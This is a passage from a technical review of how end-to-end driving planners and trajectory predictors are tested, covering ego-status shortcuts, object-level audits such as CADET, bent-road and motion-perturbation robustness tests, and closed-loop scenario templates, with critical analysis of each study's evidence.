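Many end-to-end planners also receive the car's ego status, which includes its speed and acceleration. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, examined how much of the planners' accuracy on nuScenes came from this input. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, on ego status and a driving command (such as "turn left") without camera images, and compared it with the planners UniAD and VAD. The results in the table are averages over one, two and three seconds. The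 kerb rate is how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road.

| Planner | Camera images | Ego status | Displacement error | Kerb rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 3.82% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 1.93% |

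Ego-MLP had the lowest displacement error, although it had no information about the road. Li and colleagues point out that 73.9% of nuScenes driving is straight ahead, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough. But UniAD without ego status crossed the kerb less often than Ego-MLP, even though its displacement error was nearly three times as large. Its cameras apparently helped it stay on the road, which displacement error didn't show.

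Ego-MLP's score shows that a planner can do well on this benchmark without images. The team altered the inputs of the trained VAD model to test whether a planner with both kinds of input uses its images.

| Change to VAD's input | Displacement error | Collision rate | Kerb rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
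| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

With blank images, VAD's object detection failed completely, but its displacement error rose by only 9 cm. Its collision rate rose by nearly two thirds and its kerb rate by half, so the images mattered more for safety than the displacement error suggests. Giving VAD false speeds had a much larger effect, and the error was roughly proportional to the change in speed, as it would be for a planner that just multiplied speed by time.

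The comparison is somewhat biased against the images, because blanking an image only removes information, while a false speed supplies wrong information. A fairer test would replace the images with those from a different scene.

Li and colleagues also found a case in which visual information reduced collisions in turns but the overall collision rate rose. When they trained a simple planner without ego status to recognise the map from its cameras, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Turns made up only 13% of the test scenes, so the overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%.

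### Vision-language planners

Many recent planners are built on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and can write out their reasoning before they produce a path. These planners often receive the car's speed and recent motion as text.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained such planners on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a benchmark based on real driving logs. One planner received images together with text about the car's motion and route, and another received only the text. They scored 92.60 and 92.54 in closed-loop tests, so the images made almost no difference.

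The team also tried the fairer test of swapping in images from a contradictory scene. The score of a planner that writes out its reasoning fell only from 92.38 to 92.27. The same kind of planner scored 79.19 when trained on images without the text. A planner can therefore do some driving from images alone, but training does little to make it use them when the text already gives its speed.

These tests covered at most three seconds of driving, and the other road users didn't react to the car. In that time, a car's current motion largely determines where it will be, so camera input could do little to improve the score.

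Images may matter more in more dangerous scenarios. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the image from Impromptu-VLA, which also receives three seconds of motion history as text. The model's displacement error on nuScenes rose by 7.1%, from 0.311 m to 0.333 m, and its score on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop safety test, fell by 14.6%.

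He and colleagues conclude that closed-loop driving depends more on vision, but their evidence is weak. The model crashed in 76.6% of scenarios even with normal images, so altered images had little room to make it less safe. Shuffling large blocks of the image raised its score by 8.0%, which suggests that changes of that size may have little to do with how well the model understands the scene. Reducing the image's resolution by 90% lowered the score by 31.5%, more than removing the image did, so a degraded image may be worse for the model than no image.

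Some planners clearly depend on their sensors. *AppleVLM* (2026) reports a driving score of 59.2 with all inputs, 29.8 without camera images and 2.6 with language alone. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) reports that, on another benchmark, removing ego status lowered a score of about 86.8 by only 0.629 points. That comparison is between separately trained models, so it shows that a planner can learn to drive without ego status, but not how much a planner relies on it when it is available.

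### Obstacles that a model encodes but does not avoid

A planner may drive into an obstacle because it hasn't detected the obstacle, because it can't produce a braking path, or because the obstacle has too little effect on the path it plans. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language driving model from NVIDIA.

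One test used pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator that were identical except for a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 m ahead in the car's lane. When the obstacle was present, 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into it. Yet a linear classifier using the model's internal image features could distinguish scenes with and without the obstacle almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model had therefore encoded the obstacle's presence, though this doesn't prove that its planning stage used the information.

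Next, the team used the obstacle's exact position to guide the path generator towards stopping in time, without changing the model's weights. Only 14.5% of paths then hit the obstacle. All of these started 8 m away, where a car or truck left no room to stop. The model could therefore produce braking paths, which leaves the third explanation.

Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time in 120 clips of unusual real driving, such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic. Removing the car's motion history changed the planned movement along the road about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. Sideways movement depended more on the cameras.

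Another of the team's results is weaker evidence. In 273 moments from real recordings, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but not with the distance to an object ahead (0.009). The objects were mostly vehicles parked at the kerb, which the car didn't need to brake for, so even a good planner's path wouldn't depend on their distance. The paired scenes are stronger evidence because the obstacle is in the car's lane.

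The failure persisted in closed-loop tests, where the model could replan as it approached a stationary vehicle initially 40 m ahead. Across 24 scenes, adding the vehicle increased front collisions from about one in four runs to about four in five. nuScenes would rarely expose this failure because it contains only a few frames in which a moving car approaches a stationary obstacle in its lane at speed.

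### Planted cues

Testers seldom know for certain which features of real images are spurious, so they can plant a spurious cue themselves. They mark each training image with an icon that corresponds to the driver's action, then check how the trained model drives when the icon no longer indicates what an expert would do. The icon plays the same role as the dashboard light in the standard example of causal confusion.

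In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) drew icons along the top of CARLA images. A red circle represented a brake light. Arrows showed the steering direction, and their thickness showed the throttle at the previous time step. During a test drive, the previous action is the model's own, so an icon that repeats it gives no new information about the right action.

AutoFocus-IL is a training method that discourages a model from using such cues. A separate vision-language model picks out the objects that matter for driving, and the method turns them into an importance map $g$, with values from 0 to 1. If $\psi$ stands for the driving network's image features, training minimises

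$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda\,\lVert(1-g)\odot\psi^2\rVert_2$$

The first term penalises differences from the expert's actions, and the second penalises activity in unimportant parts of the image. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication location by location, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives driving scores and standard errors over 20 runs.

| Routes | Without icons | With icons |
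|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 62.36 ± 3.89 | 44.73 ± 3.94 |
| New | 30.17 ± 2.83 | 26.76 ± 2.80 |

The icons lowered the score by 17.6 points on familiar routes, even though the method should suppress them. The 3.4-point drop on new routes could be due to chance.

AutoFocus-IL improved driving even without planted icons, where ordinary imitation scored 47.83 on familiar routes and 12.20 on new ones. The improvement doesn't prove that the ordinary images contained spurious cues, because directing a network towards important objects could also help it learn from just 200 demonstrations.

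*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used eye-tracking to find which parts of an image mattered to human experts. In tests on 15 Atari games, the previous action was displayed on the screen as a planted cue, which lowered the score of ordinary imitation in every game, by between 1% and 64%. In CARLA, GABRIL improved driving scores by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones, but those tests used ordinary images, so they don't show how well it handles a planted cue when driving.

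A planted icon is simpler and more consistent than most cues in real traffic. Testing with one can show that a training method is vulnerable to shortcuts, but not how often real recordings contain such shortcuts.

### CADET, an audit of individual objects

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches for spurious features in a trained planner without retraining it. The method works on planners that keep a separate internal vector, called a query, for each detected object. It measures how much each object affects the plan and compares this with an estimate of whether the object could physically matter.

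1. Remove query $i$, rerun the planning stage and measure the change in the path. If $f(Q,e)$ is the plan from all queries $Q$ and ego status $e$, and $f_{\setminus i}(Q,e)$ is the plan without query $i$, the reliance is

$$r_i=\lVert f(Q,e)-f_{\setminus i}(Q,e)\rVert_2$$

2. Divide $r_i$ by the largest such change in the scene to get an influence $\tilde I_i$ between 0 and 1.

3. Estimate whether the object could physically affect the car's path:

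$$\rho_i=c_i\cdot\max(\pi_i,\tau_i)\cdot\omega_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the detection confidence, $\pi_i$ measures how much the object or its expected movement overlaps the car's driving corridor, $\tau_i$ rises as the time to collision falls, and $\omega_i$ is a weight for the type of object.

4. Calculate the Physics-grounded Causal Reliance score:

$$\mathrm{PCR}_i=\tilde I_i\,(1-\rho_i)\,(1+\lambda\sigma_i)$$

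The term $\sigma_i$ measures how much the influence varies across conditions such as weather, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $\rho_i$ is at least 0.6, the score becomes zero. CADET flags an object if its score is above 0.5.

Guo and colleagues tested the score on SpurGen, a set of 400 artificial scenes with a simple planner that they programmed to take shortcuts. The planner braked for roadside mailboxes in all weather and for billboards only in sunshine. The mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and an average $\rho$ of 0.06. If $\sigma$ is ignored, these values give a score of 0.84 × 0.94 = 0.79, so CADET would flag a typical mailbox. Vehicles in or entering the car's path had a similar influence (0.76), but their average $\rho$ of 0.78 would keep CADET from flagging a typical one.

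Precision is the share of flagged objects that are spurious, recall is the share of spurious objects that the method flags, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physical estimate alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Variation across conditions alone | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Influence alone also flags vehicles that the planner should respond to, while the physical estimate alone flags harmless trees that the planner already ignores. Combining the two removes most errors of both kinds.

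### Why the first stability test was circular

A planner that ignores irrelevant objects should produce the same plan when a tester deletes them. In their first stability test, Guo and colleagues deleted every object with $\rho$ below 0.2 and gave a score of 1 if the plan didn't change.

They rejected this test because a repair could pass it automatically. If the repair already hides every object with $\rho$ below 0.2, the test has nothing to delete. The plan then can't change, and the score is exactly 1 even if $\rho$ is wrong for every object.

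The team replaced it with two tests that don't use $\rho$ to choose the objects. One deletes objects that are irrelevant by construction, and the other inserts a new irrelevant object and checks whether the plan changes.

| Repair | Original test | Known objects deleted | New object inserted | Share of objects hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.822 | 0% |
| Hide all objects with low $\rho$ | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 67% |
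| Hide objects flagged by CADET | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.969 | 13% |

Hiding all objects with low $\rho$ still gives the most stable plans, but it does so by hiding two thirds of the scene. As with deletions from a predictor's input, a stability score is useful only if testers also check that the planner still responds to real hazards.

### Results on a real planner

Guo and colleagues also audited SparseDrive, a pretrained end-to-end planner, on 81 nuScenes frames. On average, removing an object with high $\rho$ changed the plan 9.5 times as much as removing one with low $\rho$. This suggests that SparseDrive mostly responds to objects in or near its path.

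They also report that the most influential low-$\rho$ object in each frame affected the plan about as much as an average high-$\rho$ object (0.048 and 0.046). This compares a maximum with an average. Each frame contained about 40 low-$\rho$ objects, so the largest effect among them would be well above their average even if the differences were random. CADET also assigns an influence of 1 to the most influential object in every frame, so it can flag an object even when removing it barely changes the path.

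Hiding the flagged objects raised SparseDrive's displacement error from 0.89 m to 0.96 m and its collision rate from 0.00% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues argue that the rise of less than 0.1 m in displacement error shows that this measure can't detect a change in what a planner relies on. But the new plans stayed close to the old ones, so any measure based on the planned path would have changed little.

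The evidence that hiding these objects improved SparseDrive is also weak. Its stability score rose only from 0.887 to 0.896, and this was measured with the original, circular score because nobody had established which objects in the real frames were irrelevant. Displacement error also rose slightly, which might mean that some of the hidden objects had been useful.

### Physical and informational relevance

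CADET assumes that an object should not affect the plan unless the object can physically affect the car's path. But an object that can't do so can still carry information about a hazard.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a bend that hides a stationary queue in its lane, 120 m ahead. Brake lights are visible in the next lane, but those vehicles stay out of the car's path, so their $\rho$ is 0. If they influence the plan more than any other object, their PCR score is at least 1 and CADET hides them. Braking immediately would require a deceleration of 30² / (2 × 120) = 3.75 m/s². If the car starts braking only when the queue comes into view at 60 m, it needs 7.5 m/s², close to an emergency stop.

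The value of the warning depends on how often the lights and the queue occur together. Suppose 1% of such bends hide a queue, and brake lights appear in the next lane at 80% of those bends and 4% of the others. Seeing the lights then raises the probability of a queue from 1% to

$$\frac{0.01\times0.80}{0.01\times0.80+0.99\times0.04}=17\%$$

An object $X$ is informationally relevant to a hazard $H$ if it reveals something about the hazard that the rest of the input $R$ does not. In terms of mutual information,

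$$I(H;X\mid R)>0$$

Physical relevance depends on whether the object could collide with the car or obstruct its path.

| Object | Physically relevant | Informationally relevant | Should affect the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car in the lane | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brake lights in the next lane before a hidden queue | No | Yes | Yes |
| Roadside mailbox | No | No | No |

CADET gives the brake lights and the mailbox the same low physical estimate, so it can't tell a useful warning from a shortcut. SpurGen doesn't test this distinction, because its off-path objects are either harmless clutter or deliberate shortcuts. The F1 of 0.92 therefore measures how well CADET finds shortcuts when no off-path object gives a useful warning.

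CADET could also wrongly flag an uncertain detection, such as one at night, as a spurious feature. If the planner detects a vehicle directly ahead with a confidence of 0.3, and the class weight is 1, $\rho$ can't exceed 0.3. If that vehicle has the greatest influence on the plan, its PCR score is at least 0.7, so CADET flags it.

Guo and colleagues have good reason not to rely on driving data alone, because recordings can't always reveal a shortcut, as the dashboard-light example showed. A simulated test could help by making the hidden queue visible. A planner that uses brake lights as a warning should depend on them less once it can see the queue, but one that has learned to brake for mailboxes may still brake for them on a clear road. Until someone runs this test, CADET's flags are better suited to human review than to hiding objects automatically in a moving car.

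### Changing features inside Wayformer

Testers can also change a model's internal features directly. *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) does this with a smaller version of Wayformer, a trajectory predictor that compresses the scene into a list of numbers and predicts paths from that list. Each number can reflect several things at once, such as a bend and a nearby cyclist, which makes it hard to interpret.

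The team trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which most values are zero. If $x$ is the original list, $z$ the longer one and $\hat x$ the reconstruction,

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x)\bigr)\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z$$

The matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ contain learned weights, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps only the 128 largest values. The longer list had 49,152 features, of which 26,999 were ever active.

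Motzkus and colleagues interpreted features by looking at the scenes that activated them most strongly. One feature seemed to represent slight right turns and another dense traffic. A third responded to only one scenario, which may mean that the model had memorised it. They assigned these meanings by eye and acknowledged that some features were ambiguous.

Feature 6958 was most active in left turns. When the team increased its value in randomly chosen scenes, the predicted paths shifted to the left. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the team changed the feature while keeping the scene the same. The change also had a larger effect than similar changes to the other features compared.

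Even without a deliberate change, replacing $x$ with the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat x$ moved the predictions by an average of 26 cm, compared with an average error of 135 cm against the true paths. The 26 cm figure measures the distance from the original model's most confident path to the closest new path, so the most confident new path may have moved further.

Increasing feature 6958 can make Wayformer predict a left turn, but this doesn't show that the feature is necessary for that prediction. Setting it to zero in scenes with real left turns would test that. Increasing the feature also doesn't identify which part of the scene activates it. To test whether the model relies on a critical cue such as a lead car's braking, researchers would need to find internal features that respond to the braking, switch them off, and see whether the model still predicts that the car behind will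 slow down.

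## Tests that alter roads and the movements of other road users

In a search-based test, a program tries many changes to a recorded scene and keeps the one that produces the worst prediction. This differs from deleting a road user or blanking a camera image, where the tester chooses the change in advance. The program's changes have to be physically possible, because a developer learns little from a failure in a scene that could never occur.

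### The search as an optimisation problem

Suppose the program alters the past motion of one vehicle. Let $X$ be the vehicle's recorded past positions, $Y$ its recorded future, $g$ the trajectory predictor and $E$ the prediction error. The program looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ E\bigl(g(X+\delta),Y\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta_t\rVert\le d,\quad v_t\le v_{\max},\quad |a_t|\le a_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t$$

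where $v_t$ and $a_t$ are the speed and acceleration on the altered path. The first limit keeps the vehicle within $d$ metres of its original position at each moment, and the other two rule out motion that no car could perform.

If the tester can access the model's internal calculations, the program can work out which small shifts in other road users' movements increase the prediction error fastest. Otherwise, it compares the model's outputs for many candidate shifts. To test how the model uses the map, the program varies the shape of the road and looks for predicted paths that leave it.

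### Bending the road ahead

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, bent the roads in scenes from the Argoverse dataset. They kept the road behind the car and the first 5 m ahead as recorded, and shifted every map point beyond that sideways. If $u$ is the distance past the first 5 m, the shift for a smooth turn is

$$f(u)=c\,u^{p}\quad\text{for } 0\le u\le L$$

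after which the road continues straight at the angle it has reached. With $L=10$ m, $c=0.002$ and $p=3$, one of the paper's examples, a straight road has moved 2 m sideways at the end of the curve and then runs at about 31° to its old direction. A double turn subtracts a second copy of the curve further along, which brings the road back to its original direction. A ripple swings from side to side:

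$$f(u)=A\,\bigl(1-\cos(2\pi k u)\bigr)$$

A recorded car might be going too fast for the new bend. The team therefore calculated a maximum speed from the tightest radius $R$ on the altered road, the friction coefficient $\mu=0.7$ and gravity $g$:

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu g R}$$

The smooth turn above has a minimum radius of about 12.7 m, which limits the car's speed to 9.3 m/s (34 km/h). If the car's past motion was faster than this, the team slowed it down. They also ran a rule-based program that follows the centre of the lane and obeys a model of how vehicles move. It stayed on the road in the altered scenes, so a drivable path existed.

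The hard off-road rate is the percentage of scenes in which at least one predicted point lies off the road. In the supplement, Bahari and colleagues recalculated it without scenes where an off-road prediction is nearly impossible, such as those with a stationary car.

| Predictor | Original scenes | Altered scenes | Altered scenes without trivial ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% | 99% |
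| WIMP | 1% | 63% | 82% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% | 81% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LaneGCN's rise from 1% to 81% therefore covers only scenes in which the car was moving, and the figure for all scenes is 66%. Both figures count a forecast as a failure even if only one point is off the road. On average, 23% of LaneGCN's predicted points were off the road across all the altered scenes.

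### What the bent roads reveal about map use

In most of the training scenes that Bahari and colleagues examined, a car's past motion was enough to forecast its path. A car halfway round a corner, for example, is already turning. In the altered scenes, the car has been driving straight and only the map shows the bend. The team hypothesized that the predictors fail because they mostly extend past motion.

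Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) provided more direct evidence in *Stay on Track*. They ran LaneGCN and MultiPath++ on the same kind of altered roads and found that the predicted paths hardly changed when the road bent, which means the models made little use of this critical feature.

The predictors may still use the map in some situations. Ettinger and colleagues found that adding a map substantially reduced average error, and a predictor could use the map to choose between two exits at a junction but still fail to follow an unfamiliar bend.

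Withholding the target's past motion would force a predictor to use the map, but it also reduces accuracy. When Hallgarten and colleagues trained LaneGCN this way, its minADE on ordinary scenes rose from 0.645 m to 0.983 m. They had more success with lane-based coordinates, which describe each position by its distance along a lane and its offset to the side. These coordinates reduced off-road predictions on altered roads by more than 90%, although LaneGCN's minADE on ordinary scenes rose to 0.737 m.

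Lane-based coordinates straighten the road before the model receives it, so a model that continues straight ahead will follow the bend. The improvement is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to interpret a map. These coordinates also reduced the off-road probability of a formula that assumes constant acceleration, from 14.5% to 0.1% on ordinary scenes.

Bahari and colleagues trained LaneGCN for ten more rounds on a mixture of original and altered scenes. This cut its hard off-road rate on altered scenes from 66% to 46% and left its displacement error on the original scenes unchanged. LaneGCN can therefore use the map better than it does after ordinary training. But the retrained model still failed in nearly half of the altered scenes, even though they contained the same three types of bend it had trained on.

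The team also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for roads that resembled the altered ones. LaneGCN's forecast left the road at some of the places they found but not at others. These examples show that such road shapes exist, but not how often drivers meet them or how cars approach them.

### Later tests on bent roads

Newer predictors fail in the same way. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested HPTR, a transformer, on 100 scenes from Argoverse 2. Bending the roads in these scenes raised its hard off-road rate from 1.5% to 66%.

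They then built a version of HPTR that can only predict paths between the left and right boundaries of the permitted lanes. Its failure rate on the bent roads was 1%, and the remaining failures came from small errors in smoothing the boundaries. The minADE on ordinary scenes rose slightly, from 0.88 m to 0.95 m. The constraint works well for cars that stay on the road, but it could prevent the model from predicting that a car will leave the road, which matters in some emergencies.

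*A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) averaged its off-road score over different types and degrees of bend instead of taking the worst result. On Argoverse 2, bending the road raised the score about fourfold for AutoBots and sixfold for Wayformer. A training penalty for leaving the road reduced Wayformer's score on bent roads from 4.16 to 1.69, still well above its score of 0.68 on unaltered roads without the penalty.

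### Small changes to past motion

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) changed another vehicle's past movements but not the road. They shifted each past position by up to 1 m, which usually keeps a car in its lane. They also kept the vehicle's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of their averages in the dataset.

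The team tested three predictors on three datasets, with 100 scenes from each. The altered paths raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. On the Apolloscape dataset, even shifts of at most 20 cm raised ADE by 86%.

Such errors can affect the self-driving car's behaviour. In one scene, shifts of at most half a metre made a predictor forecast that a car in the next lane would cut in, although it was going straight on. The planner would then have braked at 12 m/s², which could cause a rear-end collision.

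Zhang and colleagues recommend using maps to make predictors more robust, but their results only partly support this. On nuScenes, the altered paths raised the ADE of Trajectron++ from 5.31 m to 8.73 m without a map and from 2.69 m to 6.81 m with one. The version with a map was more accurate on both the original and the altered paths, but its error rose more, both in metres and as a percentage.

The altered paths often switched between speeding up and slowing down, so the team tried smoothing them. They also added random variations to the training data. The table shows how three defences changed the prediction error on Apolloscape.

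| Defence | Error on altered paths | Error on ordinary paths |
|---|---|---|
| Random variations and smoothing during training | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every path, without retraining | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only paths that a detector flags | −12% | +6% |

None of these defences comes close to reversing the damage. They also make forecasts less accurate in ordinary driving, which a car would encounter far more often than a deliberately misleading path. The detector flagged 88% of altered paths but also 27% of ordinary ones.

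Another defence, randomized smoothing, runs the predictor on many randomly shifted copies of the past motion and combines the results. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies it to Trajectron++ and ADAPT and describes systematic defences for trajectory predictors as still largely unexplored.

### Keeping the driver's manoeuvre intact

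When a program alters a vehicle's past movements, the recorded future may no longer be the right answer. Suppose a car is about to turn left, and the program changes its approach so much that it can no longer make the turn. A forecast that the car will go straight is then correct, but the test compares it with the recorded left turn and counts a large error.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, a study from Delft University of Technology, addressed this by altering the past and the future together. Their program changes the driver's control inputs, acceleration $a$ and path curvature $\kappa$, and calculates the resulting speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ step by step:

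$$v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t\,\Delta t\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t$$

The program could change acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. To preserve the manoeuvre, it also had to keep the path within 0.9 m of the original.

The team tested Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns by 16 people in a driving simulator. They compared their method with two others, one that changed positions without restriction and one that used limits like those of Zhang and colleagues. Each method searched for changes that would maximise the average prediction error over the next 1.2 seconds.

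| Change to the recorded path | Average error | Average acceleration required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions, with no physical limits | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Past positions, with Zhang-style limits | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Past control inputs | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Past and future control inputs | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

An acceleration of 49.4 m/s² is about five times that of gravity, far more than any ordinary car can reach. When the control inputs were realistic and the manoeuvre was preserved, most of the increase in error disappeared, but the error was still about twice its normal size.

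### Collisions that the forecast missed

Schumann and colleagues also searched for a more dangerous kind of failure, in which the forecast looks safe but the vehicle's actual path leads to a collision. The program altered the turning car's path so that the car would hit the oncoming self-driving car, while keeping the forecast close to the one for the original path.

It succeeded in at least 70% of cases. With realistic control inputs, the largest shift in a car's past position averaged 5 to 7 cm, and only about 2% of the predicted paths hit the self-driving car. The team made each forecast at about the last moment the self-driving car could still stop before the junction.

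This result doesn't necessarily mean that Trajectron++ missed a warning sign. The past had hardly changed, and the program could alter the driver's actions after the forecast. An extra 2 m/s² of acceleration for 1.2 s moves a car about 1.4 m further along its path, which could turn a near miss into a collision that no predictor could predict from the past alone.

The collision test was also less strict about the manoeuvre. In an earlier thesis version of the study, Hagenus (2024) explains that the colliding path had to be physically possible, but the limit that preserves the manoeuvre applied to the forecast instead of the path. The result is better evidence that a planner should allow for several possible futures than that the predictor misinterpreted the driver's behaviour.

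### The dispute over realism

Schumann and colleagues argue that large errors in earlier tests probably came partly from motion that no vehicle could perform, and that simple filters could detect such motion. *DTP-Attack* (2026) likewise criticises existing tests for using artificial limits that don't capture real vehicle dynamics well.

The Delft comparison may exaggerate the problem with Zhang and colleagues' original results, however. The simulator data included crashes with extreme accelerations, which loosened any limits based on the data, as Schumann and colleagues acknowledge. The time between recorded positions matters too. If a program shifts one position by $d$ and leaves its neighbours in place, the implied acceleration changes by

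$$\frac{2d}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

Shifting one position by 10 cm changes the calculated acceleration by 20 m/s² when positions are 0.1 s apart, as in the Delft study, but by only 0.8 m/s² when they are 0.5 s apart, as in two of Zhang and colleagues' three datasets. The same shift can therefore require an impossible movement in one dataset and an easy one in another. Longer intervals between positions also leave more of the motion unchecked.

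Testers could respond to the criticism by setting stricter physical limits, but recordings of real vehicles are noisy, so strict limits can reject real tracks too. Abouelazm and colleagues checked the real vehicle tracks in Argoverse 2 against limits on acceleration and curvature, and 28.9% of them broke a limit at least once.

A path can also be physically possible but one that a driver wouldn't normally take. Hallgarten and colleagues point out that if a car swerves within its lane, it may be reasonable to predict that it will enter the opposite lane. The test would count that prediction as an error if the car then straightened up. Limits on the manoeuvre reduce this problem, but they can't establish what a sensible observer would have predicted.

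Bent roads are less open to this objection, because the car's past motion is ordinary apart from any reduction in speed. But a driver approaching a sharp bend would often start to slow down or steer before reaching it, and the altered recording doesn't include this. The other road users in an altered recording also don't react to the change, whereas those in generated traffic can.

### Tests of newer predictors with realistic limits

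*STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) repeated the control-input test on newer predictors, using recordings of German roundabouts. The table gives minADE for predictors trained on these roundabouts, each tested on paths altered to mislead it.

| Predictor | Unaltered paths | Shifts up to 0.25 m | Shifts up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 m | 1.82 m | 2.32 m |
| AutoBot | 1.65 m | 14.48 m | 14.49 m |
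| Wayformer | 1.36 m | 10.18 m | 10.23 m |

ADAPT's error rose by 34% at the largest shift, while the errors of the other two models rose to between seven and nine times their original values. The paper concludes that large predictors are very susceptible to such changes, and that a path designed to cause errors in one model can also cause errors in another.

The results for AutoBot and Wayformer, however, cast doubt on whether the search caused their failures. If it did, larger permitted shifts should produce larger errors, as they did for ADAPT. A path designed for one predictor should also usually increase that predictor's error most. But AutoBot's error was about 14.5 m whichever model the search targeted, and Wayformer did slightly worse on paths designed for ADAPT (10.31 m) than on its own.

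This pattern suggests that most of the error came from something common to all the altered recordings, possibly the smoothing that *STEP* applies to them. Running the predictors on smoothed paths without any search would test this. Until then, ADAPT's modest increase in error is the clearest sign that newer predictors remain sensitive to small, realistic changes in motion, though the evidence from bent roads is stronger.

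### Worst cases and failure rates

HPTR's 66% off-road rate on bent roads does not mean that it fails on 66% of bends. Abouelazm and colleagues tried each of the three types of bend 18 times per scene, making 54 attempts, and one failure was enough to count the scene. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of failure, the share of scenes with at least one failure would be

$$1-0.98^{54}=66\%$$

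The real attempts aren't independent, because sharp bends cause more failures than gentle ones. But the example shows how a search can produce a high failure rate per scene even when the rate per attempt is low.

The result also depends on how well the program searches and which changes it is allowed to make. Bahari and colleagues found off-road predictions from LaneGCN in 66% of scenes by trying a fixed set of bends in the road, but in only 40% to 45% with three more elaborate search methods. With the gentlest bends, the rate was 8%.

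Like other constructed tests, these tests can't be used to estimate how often a predictor would fail on the road without data on how often each situation occurs. A search looks for any change that causes a failure, regardless of how often the resulting situation occurs. This makes it an efficient way to find a weakness, and a fair way to compare a predictor before and after a repair if the search is equally thorough both times.

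A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists, since a better search might find one. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses randomized smoothing to calculate a certified radius for pedestrian predictors. If the input changes by less than this radius, the smoothed forecast is guaranteed to stay within set bounds. The guarantee covers even changes that no search has tried, but the original forecast may still be inaccurate.

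## Dangerous scenarios in simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, the vehicle acts on its model's output and other road users can respond, so a tester can see whether a bad forecast leads to a crash. A bad forecast often doesn't lead to one, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* that an error in one component does not necessarily affect the whole system.

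### Writing a scenario as a template

A scenario template fixes the events and leaves some quantities open. In a cut-in, for example, a car from the next lane moves into the vehicle's lane a short distance ahead. The tester fixes the road and the manoeuvre, then sets a range for each car's speed and for the gap between them. A program picks values from these ranges, and each set of values gives one scenario to simulate.

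Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and the other car cuts in at a steady 12 m/s, so the gap closes at $u = 8$ m/s. If the planner starts to brake after a delay of $t_d$ seconds and then brakes at a rate $a$, it avoids a collision only if the gap is larger than

$$g_{\min}=u\,t_d+\frac{u^2}{2a}$$

With hard braking at 8 m/s², the distance needed is 8 m if the planner's delay is 0.5 s and 16 m if it is 1.5 s. Even with no delay, the planner would need 4 m.

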